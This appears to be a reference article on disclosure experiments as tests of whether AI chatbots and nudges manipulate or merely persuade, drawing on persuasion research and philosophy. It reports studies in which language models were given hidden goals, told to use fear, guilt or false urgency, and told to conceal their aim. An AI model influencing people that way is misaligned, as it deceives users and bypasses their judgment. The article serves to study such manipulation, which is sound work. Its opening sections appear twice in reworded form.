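# Disclosure and Forewarning Experiments as Tests for Manipulation

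## What is a publicity test, and how can an experiment carry one out?

In a disclosure experiment, researchers tell people that someone is trying to influence them and measure how much of the influence remains. If they tell people before the influence occurs, it is called forewarning. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such experiments on speeches, advertisements, survey questions and default options (the options that take effect if a person does nothing). In 2025 and 2026 they also ran them on conversations with AI chatbots. Either kind of experiment can serve as a publicity test, which is a check on whether an influence could be openly admitted. The experimental version checks more specifically whether the influence still works once its target knows about it.

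The test matters for AI because developers and regulators want to know whether a model manipulates people or merely persuades them. Provisionally, persuasion is influence through honest reasons and evidence that a person can weigh, and manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts that weighing, for instance by concealment, pressure or the exploitation of a bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line but calls it contentious in practice, since researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, which allows for manipulation that is open. If manipulation were covert by definition, disclosing an influence would automatically stop it from counting as manipulation, and an experiment would be unnecessary.

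### The measurement problem

Most studies of AI persuasion record how far opinions moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, defines success as a measurable change in belief, attitude or intended behaviour after contact with the model's text. That is a reasonable measure of influence, but it does not distinguish between kinds of influence. A chatbot that moves a voter 12 points by citing accurate hospital waiting times gets the same score as one that moves the same voter 12 points by inventing a deadline. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, has the same problem because it defines a significant shift of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation". Two of the models it covers score 98.8% on that measure, and a reader cannot tell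 from the figure whether they argued well or cheated.

One way to look for manipulation is to count the manipulative tactics in transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that was given a hidden goal and told to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Others talked with the same model when it was given a hidden goal but no such tactics, and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards. A second language model then searched the replies in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model had been told to manipulate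 and in 8.8% when it had not.

The two groups who had talked with the model nevertheless showed no significant difference in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. In finance and health, however, the instructions to manipulate did raise some of the belief measures. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to come round to the model's position. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the change they record may come from both persuasion and manipulation. Counting the model's manipulative cues and measuring people's final beliefs doesn't show how people came to hold those beliefs.

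Disclosure experiments try to find out how an influence works by revealing it to people and measuring how much of its effect remains. They assume that a good argument should still persuade a listener who knows the speaker wants to win, while a trick should fail once the listener has seen it. Either assumption could be false, and philosophers disagree about whether an influence must keep working after it is disclosed to count as open.

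### What to reveal, and when

"Disclosure" covers several kinds of information. Identity disclosure gives only the source, for example that the other party is an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbots since August 2026. Intent disclosure says that the system is meant to change the listener's mind and in which direction, for example towards supporting a policy. A notice could also admit the aim without naming the side, which would put listeners on guard without telling them which way they might be pushed. Tactic disclosure names or explains the technique. A notice could also state the expected size of the effect, for example that people who have this conversation typically move 12 points towards the policy. Anyone who wanted to undo the influence could then subtract that number.

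The result can depend on which of these a notice contains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. An experimenter who had tried only the AI label would have concluded that the influence persists despite disclosure. Because the fuller notice disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

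The categories also overlap, because naming a source can reveal a motive. Asking people how likely they are to do something can change whether they do it. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, asked students such questions about flossing or fatty food and printed a sponsor's name under some of them. On a seven-point scale, students rated how far the question seemed meant to persuade at 2.43 with no sponsor, 3.20 with a medical or dental association, and 5.89 with a trade body that stood to profit, such as a fictitious association of dental-product manufacturers. Although each label named only a source, the trade body's name also disclosed an intent.

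The timing of the notice is a separate choice, and it affects how people can respond. If the notice comes before or during the influence, they can argue against the message as it arrives. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) note in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that forewarning works better when some time passes between the warning and the message, because people use the gap to prepare objections. If the notice comes afterwards, people have to find and undo a change that has already happened.

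Two sets of experiments on hidden advertising found opposite effects of disclosure timing. *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013) reports that disclosing subtle product placements made attitudes to the brand less favourable only when the disclosure came after the placement. *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014) reports that a notice before or during sponsored television content led viewers to recognise it as advertising, process it critically and think less of the brand, whereas a notice at the end had no such effect. The difference in materials may fully explain the conflicting results. In any case, a finding that an influence "survives disclosure" is hard to interpret without knowing what the notice revealed and when it appeared.

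### Three groups and a ratio

In the smallest adequate experiment, researchers randomly assign people to three groups, or arms. The first receives no influence. The second receives the influence without the disclosure, and the difference between these two groups is the influence's ordinary effect. The third receives the same influence, word for word if possible, with the disclosure.

Suppose the outcome is support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Average support is 50 without the influence, 62 with the influence undisclosed and 56 with it disclosed. The ordinary effect is 12 points and the effect under disclosure is 6. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the surviving share:

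surviving share = (disclosed − no influence) / (undisclosed − no influence) = (56 − 50) / (62 − 50) = 0.5

Half of the effect remained after disclosure, a share of 0.5. A share of 1 would mean that disclosure did not reduce the effect, and a share of 0 would mean that it eliminated the effect. This reference calculates the share to compare experiments that report results in different units. It is not an established index, and the researchers cited here did not design their studies around it.

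One of the experiments by Williams and colleagues has exactly this design. They gave 108 students a short research abstract to read and then a description of Teach for America, a volunteer teaching programme. For some students, the abstract explained that questions about intentions can alter behaviour, which amounts to a tactic disclosure in advance. The rest read an abstract on an unrelated topic. The researchers recorded whether students left an address to receive more information. The rate was 11.4% among students who were not asked whether they intended to take part, 34.2% among those who got the question without the explanation, and 13.2% among those who got both. The question raised the rate by 22.8 percentage points without the explanation and by 1.8 points with it, so the surviving share is 1.8 divided by 22.8, or about 0.08.

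That looks like a near-total collapse, but each group held only 35 to 38 people. If one more student in the disclosed group had left an address, the share would have been 0.19. The ordinary effect is also suspiciously large. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 tests, reports an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for such questions, or 0.15 after correcting for unpublished null results. The direction of the 2004 finding is believable, but I would not rely on the second decimal of the share.

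## What is a publicity test, and how can an experiment carry one out?

In a disclosure experiment, researchers tell people that someone is trying to influence them and measure how much of the influence remains. Telling people before the influence arrives is called forewarning. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such experiments on speeches, advertisements, survey questions and default options (the options that take effect if a person does nothing). In 2025 and 2026, researchers also ran them on conversations with AI chatbots. All these experiments can serve as a publicity test, a check on whether the influencer could openly admit the influence. The experimental version checks, more specifically, whether the influence still works once its target knows about it.

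The test matters for AI because developers and regulators want to know whether a model manipulates people or merely persuades them. This report provisionally defines persuasion as influence through honest reasons and evidence that a person can weigh, and manipulation as influence that bypasses or corrupts that weighing, for instance by concealment, pressure or the exploitation of a bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line but calls it contentious in practice, since researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert. The word "often" matters because if manipulation were covert by definition, announcing an influence would automatically stop it from counting as manipulation, and nobody would need to run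 an experiment.

### The measurement problem

Most studies of AI persuasion record how far opinions moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, defines success as a measurable change in belief, attitude or intended behaviour after contact with the model's text. This is a reasonable measure of influence, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. If one chatbot moves a voter 12 points by citing accurate hospital waiting times and another moves the same voter 12 points by inventing a deadline, both get the same score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, treats a significant shift of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", without separating the two. Two of the models it covers score 98.8% on that measure, but a reader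 cannot tell from the figure whether they used good arguments or manipulated people.

One way to look for manipulation is to count manipulative tactics in the transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) took this approach at Google DeepMind, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that was told to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics. Others talked with the same model when it had a hidden goal but no list of tactics, and was told not to deceive. The rest read one-sided information cards. Another language model then searched the replies in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to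 manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

Yet people who had talked with the manipulative version were not significantly more likely to change their beliefs or act on them than people who had talked with the other version. In finance and health, however, the instructions to manipulate did raise some of the belief measures. People were also less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the change they record may come from both persuasion and manipulation. A count of cues describes what the model did and a belief score describes what the person ended up believing, but neither shows how the person came to believe it.

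Researchers use disclosure experiments to study how an influence works. They reveal the influence to participants and measure how much of its effect remains. The reasoning is that a good argument should still persuade listeners who know the speaker wants to win, while a trick should fail once they have seen it. Either assumption could be false, and philosophers disagree about whether an influence must keep working after disclosure to count as open.

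### What to reveal, and when

"Disclosure" can cover several kinds of information. Identity disclosure gives only the source, for example that the other party is an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbots since August 2026. Intent disclosure gives the aim and the direction, for example that the system is meant to change your mind and get you to support the policy. A notice could also admit the aim without naming the side, which would warn listeners about persuasion but not about its direction. Tactic disclosure names or explains the technique. A notice could even state the expected size of the effect, for example that people who have this conversation typically move 12 points towards the policy, so that anyone who wanted to undo the influence could subtract that amount.

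The result can depend on what the notice discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for, its method and an instruction to conceal its goal. An experimenter who had tried only the AI label would have concluded that the influence survives disclosure. Because the fuller notice disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

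The categories also overlap, because a disclosure that names only a source can reveal a motive too. In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) studied how asking people how likely they are to do something can change whether they do it. They asked students such questions about flossing or fatty food, and printed a sponsor's name under some of them. Students rated how far the question seemed meant to persuade on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.43 with no sponsor, 3.20 with a medical or dental association, and 5.89 with a trade body that stood to profit, such as a fictitious association of dental-product manufacturers.

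Experimenters also choose whether to notify people before, during or after the influence. If the notice comes before or during it, people can argue against the message as they receive it. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, note that forewarning works better when some time passes between the warning and the message, because people use that time to prepare objections. People notified afterward have to identify and undo a change that has already happened.

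Studies of hidden advertising have found opposite effects of disclosure timing. In *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013), which concerns subtle product placements, disclosure lowered attitudes to the brand only when it followed the placement. *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014) reports that in sponsored television, a notice before or during the content led viewers to recognise the content as advertising, process it critically and think less of the brand, whereas a notice at the end had no such effect. The difference in materials may fully explain the conflict. Either way, a finding that an influence "survives disclosure" means little unless we know what the notice revealed and when it appeared.

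### Three groups and a ratio

In the smallest adequate experiment, researchers randomly assign people to three groups, or arms. The first group receives no influence. The second receives the influence without disclosure, and the difference between these two groups is the ordinary effect. The third receives the same influence, word for word if possible, with the disclosure.

Suppose the outcome is support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Average support is 50 without the influence, 62 with the influence undisclosed and 56 with it disclosed. The ordinary effect is 12 points and the effect under disclosure is 6. Dividing 6 by 12 gives the surviving share:

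surviving share = (disclosed − no influence) / (undisclosed − no influence) = (56 − 50) / (62 − 50) = 0.5

Half of the effect remained after disclosure. A share of 1 would mean that disclosure did not reduce the effect, and a share of 0 that it eliminated the effect. The ratio was devised for this reference to compare experiments that report in different units, and is not an established index.

One of the experiments by Williams and colleagues has this design. They gave 108 students a short research abstract and then a description of Teach for America, a volunteer teaching programme. For some students, the abstract explained that questions about intentions can alter behaviour, which amounts to a tactic disclosure in advance. For the rest, it covered an unrelated topic. The researchers then measured whether students left an address to receive more information. Among students who weren't asked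 whether they intended to take part, 11.4% left an address, compared with 34.2% of those who were asked without the explanation and 13.2% of those who got both the question and the explanation. The surviving share is therefore (13.2 − 11.4) / (34.2 − 11.4), or about 0.08.

This apparent near-total collapse comes from groups of only 35 to 38 people. If one more student in the disclosed group had left an address, the share would have been 0.19. The ordinary effect is also suspiciously large. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 tests, puts the average effect of such questions at only 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for publication bias. The direction of the 2004 result is believable, but the exact share is unreliable.

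The experiment needs a group that receives no influence, because the fall from 62 to 56 may be a large or a small part of the effect. If support in that group were 40 instead of 50, the share of the effect that remains would be 16/22, or 0.73. If it were 56, the share would be zero. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which 43.5% of people agreed with the thesis of a machine-written propaganda article after reading it, compared with 24.4% of people who had never seen it. The article therefore accounted for about 19 points.

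Measuring the same people before and after only partly solves this problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group without a chatbot, so their figures are changes from each person's starting point. The share of 0.5 (6.3/12.6) assumes that support would otherwise have stayed the same. If answering the same questions twice had by itself raised support by 3 points, the share would be 3.3/9.6, or 0.34. The comparison group also has to be free of influence. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided information cards for comparison, so their results show how much more or less a chatbot moves people than one-sided cards do. More elaborate designs add a group that sees the notice but isn't exposed to the influence, to measure any effect of the notice alone.

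### Why a disclosure changes the response

Psychologists have two main explanations for how people respond to a disclosure. One is reactance, proposed by Jack Brehm in 1966, which is resistance that arises when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes it as a motivational state that drives people to restore that freedom. Holding one's own opinion is such a freedom, so a notice that someone is trying to change that opinion can feel like a threat. Fransen and colleagues describe the response as a mix of anger and counterarguing, which means mentally objecting to a message while receiving it. They add that it can occur even when the message is in the person's interest. In extreme cases, people move away from what the message recommends, and the surviving share drops below zero.

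The flossing question produced a reversal of this kind. Students who got the plain question reported flossing 10.00 times in the following week, compared with 6.41 times for students who were not asked. When the question named the manufacturers' association as its sponsor, students reported flossing 1.75 times, a surviving share of about −1.3. The case for flossing was as good as before, so a low share can reflect irritation with the asker rather than the quality of the influence. The size of the reversal is uncertain because it rests on self-reports, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Williams and colleagues repeated the test. Anger also does not always play a part. Among the chatbot users who saw the chatbot's instructions, counterarguing rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale while anger stayed near the bottom.

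The other explanation does not require people to feel threatened or angry. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) note that people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they pursue it, and use this persuasion knowledge to cope with them. The model centres on a "change of meaning", which happens when a person recognises a seemingly innocent question or friendly remark as a tactic and so responds to it differently. In the Teach for America experiment, the abstract raised students' rating of how far the question was meant to persuade from 1.77 to 5.24 out of 7. Students could then attempt a correction by trying to remove the unwanted influence from their judgment. However, the response need not be hostile. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make a persuader more credible, in which case the surviving share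 could exceed 1.

Correction also takes effort. Williams and colleagues had some students count their own blinks while they read the flossing question with the manufacturers' name beneath it. Students who could give the question their full attention flossed an average of 1.92 times in the next week, slightly less than the 2.66 of those who never got the question. The blink-counters flossed 4.94 times, compared with 2.70 in their comparison group, much as if the sponsor's name had not been there. They had probably noticed the name, since in a small check with another sponsor, 79% of distracted students picked the right name from a list, compared with 86% of undistracted students. For the same question and disclosure, the surviving share is about −0.3 when people can pay full attention and about 0.6 when they are counting blinks.

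## Does the publicity principle require that an influence still work once disclosed?

The surviving share shows whether an influence works on people who know about it. Most defenders of the publicity principle, which gives the publicity test its name, instead ask whether the influencer could justify the method in public, or whether the people it affects would accept it. Immanuel Kant's original examples come closest to testing whether the influence would still work once disclosed, but even Kant did not treat continued success as a sign that the influence was acceptable.

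### From Kant to nudges

Kant set out the principle in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the policy behind the action) is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if a plan would fail because announcing it would provoke universal opposition, people must oppose it because it threatens everyone with injustice. In one of his examples, a large state wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, the policy would fail because small states would unite early or rival powers would compete to take the small one. Kant took that failure as a sign that the policy was illegitimate.

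The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that Kant seems to have two tests in mind. In his general argument, the test is whether an ideal, rational public would accept the maxim, while in his examples it is whether announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose. These tests can give different results. If the police announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafiosi will hide and the raid will fail, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Conversely, a large state that knows nobody will help its neighbour can announce an unjust annexation and still carry it out. Kant recognized this second problem, offering the test only as a way to detect injustice. He warned that a maxim can be made public and still be unjust, since anyone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide their plans. Similarly, an attempt at persuasion might still work once disclosed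 because people cannot resist it.

The philosopher David Luban suggests that a plan's failure after publicity should count against it only if whatever makes it fail rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this revision of the principle. Small states have such grounds for uniting against an invader, but mafiosi have none for hiding from the police. By the same condition, if annoyance with the sponsor wiped out the effect of the flossing question in the study by Williams and colleagues, the loss of the effect is not evidence against the question.

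Luban's repair leaves open how precisely to state the maxim. "Raid this warehouse on Tuesday" and "surprise criminals when necessary" describe the same operation, but only the first fails once announced. Anyone who writes a disclosure notice must also choose how specific to be. The notice can say that a service tries to persuade its users, or it can point to the particular sentence meant to make them feel guilty.

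The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected the idea that an act is wrong if it depends on secrecy. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness they produce, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick argued that some acts do good only as long as few people copy them. Society can openly permit celibacy because the permission doesn't weaken the general wish to marry. But openly permitting lying would erode the moral sentiment that keeps lies rare. An occasional lie might therefore be right as long as nobody publicly recommends it. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should keep this opinion comparatively secret. He thought acts that are right only in secret were very rare, and he admitted that ordinary moral opinion rejects his view.

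Bernard Williams later condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend it and argue that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept it. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies by defending the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgement and teaching. If Sidgwick is right, an influence that stops working once people know about it may still have been good, and a low surviving share is no evidence of wrongdoing.

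In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) applies publicity to the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions. He imagines people choosing these principles without knowing their own place in society, and has them assume that everyone will know which principles are in force. This requires more than general compliance, since everybody could follow a principle without realising that the others follow it too. Rawls expects the shared knowledge to make cooperation more stable. He therefore requires a society's basic principles to keep working when citizens know about them, but he does not require the same of every advertisement or canteen layout.

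In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose a safeguard for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. Their "publicity principle", which they credit to Rawls, bans a government from selecting a policy it would not be able or willing to defend publicly to its own citizens. They argue that a government with an indefensible policy risks embarrassment if the policy comes out and, more importantly, treats its citizens as tools. Neither reason depends on whether the nudge would still work once disclosed. An official who publicly defends placing fruit in front of cake satisfies the principle, even if the explanation leads everyone to choose the cake.

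Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, call the publicity principle severely lacking as a safeguard and argue that a nudge can satisfy it and still be unacceptable. They also distinguish nudges that are transparent to the people concerned from those that are not. Thaler and Sunstein themselves seem to want more than a public defence, because they object to subliminal images even when a government announces it will use them.

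Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, applies a similar idea to AI. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like Thaler and Sunstein's principle, this test concerns whether the influencer is willing to disclose the influence, not whether the influence would still work once disclosed. It is only a warning sign, and it depends on the model's own judgment, so a model that saw nothing wrong with flattering people into agreement would be comfortable disclosing the flattery.

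### Defensible, acceptable, or still effective

"Publicity" can thus refer to any of three separate requirements: that the influencer could defend the method in public (defensibility), that the target would accept it if told (acceptance), or that the method would still work if the target were told (persistence). An influence can meet any one of these and fail another.

A health minister could defend graphic health warnings on cigarette packets in any forum, even though not everyone they target finds them acceptable. In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein (2016) asked 563 Americans about 34 nudges, and 74% favoured such warnings. Any smokers among the rest would still get the pictures.

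The same survey suggests that acceptance is a poor test for manipulation. People mostly judged a nudge by whether they approved of its goal and thought it fitted the interests and values of those it affected. Majorities supported several policies that Sunstein considers arguably manipulative. They opposed subliminal advertising, though a substantial minority approved of using it against smoking and overeating. A manipulative method could therefore easily pass a test of public acceptance if it served a popular cause. Answers also vary with the wording. Sunstein notes that people deny that young lives should count for more than old ones, yet most would rather save 70 children under five than 75 people over eighty.

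People can accept an influence that stops working when they are aware of it. This is easiest to see when they influence themselves. Suppose a dieter puts carrots at the front of her fridge so that she will reach for them first. She chose this method, so she can hardly object to it. But it may work best when she has forgotten about it. If she remembers why the carrots are there, she may reach past them for the cheese.

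Family life has familiar examples of influence that persists after disclosure without meeting either of the other conditions. A father might tell his adult daughter that he brings up his loneliness in every phone call so that she will feel too guilty to move abroad. He would be ashamed to defend this in front of her friends, and she might resent it but stay anyway. An experiment that compared her decision with and without the father's confession would then give a surviving share of 1.

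The surviving share measures only one of the three requirements, persistence. Researchers have to ask people whether they accept a method, ideally after explaining both the method and its purpose. Judging whether the method is defensible requires examining its justification. A developer who reports that a chatbot's influence "passes the publicity test" because the effect persisted after a notice has shown only persistence, and may be implying that the influence meets all three requirements.

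### Bovens and the dark

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) makes the best-known claim about persistence, that nudges "work best in the dark". In one of his two standard cases, a school puts healthy food early in the line and at eye level, because students tend to take what they meet there. In the other, Save More Tomorrow, employees commit next year's pay rise to their pension before they receive it. They agree more readily because people find it harder to part with money once they have it, a tendency psychologists call the endowment effect. Bovens expects both schemes to work less well if someone explains them to the students and employees.

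He thinks this is because these mechanisms influence people through something they would not count as a reason. People don't think a yoghurt is worth more because it is first in line, so a student who notices that its position swayed her will try to correct for it. In an example he borrows, people buying a car often add an expensive radio, although they would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, they try to be consistent. Some drop the radio, while others decide that if it was worth the money on the first day, it must be worth it on the second. So even when disclosure makes people reconsider, the change in their choice doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

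Bovens offers the claim about darkness as a conjecture and reports no experiment on it. Researchers have since tested it, mostly on default options, but his view of permissibility does not depend on the results. He distinguishes openness about a type of influence from openness about each instance, or token, of it. A government is open about the type if it announces that it will arrange canteens to encourage healthy eating, and open about the instance if it posts a sign next to the counter explaining that the healthier snacks come first so that customers are more likely to take them.

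Bovens requires that a watchful person be able to recognise each instance of the influence, whether or not anybody points it out. He thinks disclosing only the type of influence is not enough, because a government could also announce that it will use subliminal images. Requiring a sign at every counter would be too much, because it would weaken the nudge. A customer who looks carefully can see how the food is arranged, work out why, and complain, whereas a television viewer cannot notice a single subliminal frame without special equipment. Bovens's requirement protects people who never agreed to the policy, and it lets ordinary citizens catch a government that starts slipping in images of its own candidates.

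The philosopher most associated with the idea that nudges fail once disclosed requires that people be able to detect the influence. He accepts that it may weaken when they do, and he does not conclude that this makes a nudge illegitimate.

A chatbot may not meet even this requirement. Anyone in the canteen can look at the counter, but a person talking with a chatbot usually can't see its instructions or what it tells other people. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had instructions to conceal its goal. A careful reader might have guessed from its one-sided arguments that it was promoting a policy, but would have found it much harder to identify which sentence was meant to exploit a particular weakness. An AI label helps little because it discloses even less than the government's announcement about canteens.

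Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, ask what an experimenter could infer from the result of disclosing a nudge. If the nudge weakens, they think people have probably come to see it as contrary to their own goals, in which case the loss is a good thing. If it does not weaken, the high surviving share could mean that people regard the aim as legitimate, which is reassuring, or that they are unable to resist even though they know what is happening, which is not.

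They also describe how disclosure can change the way an influence works without changing how many people comply. A tax authority sends letters saying that 90% of citizens have already filed their taxes. Some recipients file because they automatically conform to what others do. Others have thought about fairness and are willing to pay if nearly everyone else does, so for them the figure is relevant information. If the letter also explained that it was using people's tendency to conform, some of the conformists might reflect and decide that fairness requires them to pay. The filing rate could be the same for both versions, so an unchanged rate doesn't show that the original influence still works once disclosed. Ivanković and Engelen would say that the disclosed letter no longer works as a nudge for these people, because they are now responding to a reason.

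### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

How much it matters whether an influence still works once disclosed depends on what manipulation is. The theory most favourable to disclosure is in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how the person decides, which is why Susser and his colleagues worry about companies that hold detailed personal data. The theory explains well what is distinctive about manipulation. People who are threatened know what they are up against and can resist or give in, whereas people under a hidden influence carry out somebody else's plan and think it is their own.

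This theory makes hiddenness part of the definition of manipulation, so the surviving share is nearly irrelevant. An influence that would have worked just as well in the open is still manipulative if the influencer hid it. The relevant measure is how many people in the undisclosed group realised, or could easily have realised, what the chatbot was doing.

The main objection is that some manipulation is open. The father who announces his guilt trip is one example, as are people who sulk or nag until they get their way. Their targets usually know what is going on. A defender of the hidden-influence theory can reply that these are forms of pressure, closer to coercion. That reply is somewhat plausible for relentless nagging, but less so for the guilt trip, since the father threatens nothing and the daughter remains free to leave.

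*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, applies the idea of hiddenness to machines. It proposes that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists if changing the person would improve the system's score on its training objective. The definition's main attraction is that "as if" spares researchers from having to decide whether a model really has intentions. Covertness is a matter of degree and concerns the specific ways in which the system acts to change someone. Bovens's distinction between types and instances therefore applies, since users may know that a video service is designed to hold their attention without knowing why it chose a particular video for them. Because it requires covertness, the definition has the same problem with the open guilt trip.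 It is also hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to show that a system behaves as if it intended a change, and a disclosure experiment provides evidence only about the user.

Robert Noggle has long defended a theory that allows for open manipulation, most fully in *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025). He holds that manipulators try to get their targets to make a mistake, such as believing something without good grounds, fearing something more than it deserves, or giving a consideration too much weight. The theory has the advantage of covering both trickery and pressure. A con artist induces a false belief, and the father induces more guilt than the situation warrants. People can make such a mistake even when they know how they are being influenced, as the daughter does, so an influence that still works after disclosure may still be manipulative.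 On this theory, a drop in the influence's effect after disclosure is somewhat more informative, since it may mean that people have spotted a mistake. But it may equally mean that the notice has caused one by making them distrust a sound argument.

Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) raises the main objection, that people can manipulate others while giving them good reasons. For example, a campaigner might tell a voter only true and relevant things, but choose them solely because they would move this voter, and be willing to lie if lies would work better. The voter makes no mistake, yet many people would hesitate to call this honest persuasion.

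In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulators want a particular effect and do not care whether their method helps the other person to see the reasons for it. This suits AI systems rather well, because a chatbot trained purely to shift opinions will learn to use accurate hospital statistics or invented deadlines, depending only on which works. The objection is that two chatbots could then send identical, truthful messages and only one would be manipulating. The share of the influence that survives disclosure would be the same for both, because the people in the experiment received the same words, so researchers would have to study how each system selects its messages to tell them apart.

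Christian Tarsney's test would be the easiest to combine with a disclosure experiment. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2025), he proposes that an AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. Semi-ideal conditions are roughly those in which people have the relevant information and enough time to think. The test depends on a statement's effect on its audience, as many regulators would want, and needs no theory of machine intentions.

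It also supplies a benchmark that the surviving share lacks. In the earlier example, support averaged 50 without any influence, 62 with undisclosed influence and 56 with disclosed influence. Suppose a fourth group studies the evidence at leisure. If that group ends up at 62, the undisclosed chatbot took people, on average, to where good information would have taken them, and the notice halved that movement. If it ends up at 50, the chatbot led people 12 points astray without the notice and 6 points astray with it. The surviving share is 0.5 in both cases. The disclosed group cannot stand in for the fourth group, because a notice that a chatbot is meant to change people's minds about hospitals doesn't give them the evidence on the subject.

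In practice, somebody has to decide which evidence the fourth group sees, and on a contested policy that decision may determine the answer. The test also faces an objection of principle. If a chatbot nags a smoker into quitting, and the smoker would have chosen to quit under better conditions, the nagging is not manipulation of that choice under Tarsney's test. Noggle might well count it as manipulation if it works by making the smoker give too much weight to getting some peace.

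## Do default options keep their effect when people are told about them?

Telling people about a default has rarely weakened its effect by much, contrary to Bovens's conjecture. In some experiments, people kept the default more often after a notice explained it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications and found a slight average gain from disclosure, though that gain is fragile. The reason people keep a disclosed default also matters. They may want to avoid effort, be unable to think past it, or take it for good advice.

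### The end-of-life forms

An advance directive is a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had about 760 people complete a hypothetical one online. (The paper also gives the number of participants as 1,027, without explaining the difference.) The participants, who were unpaid and about 50 years old on average, were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers. They first chose an overall goal for their care and then decided on five treatments: resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator. They could accept each treatment to prolong life, decline it for the sake of comfort, or leave the decision to somebody else.

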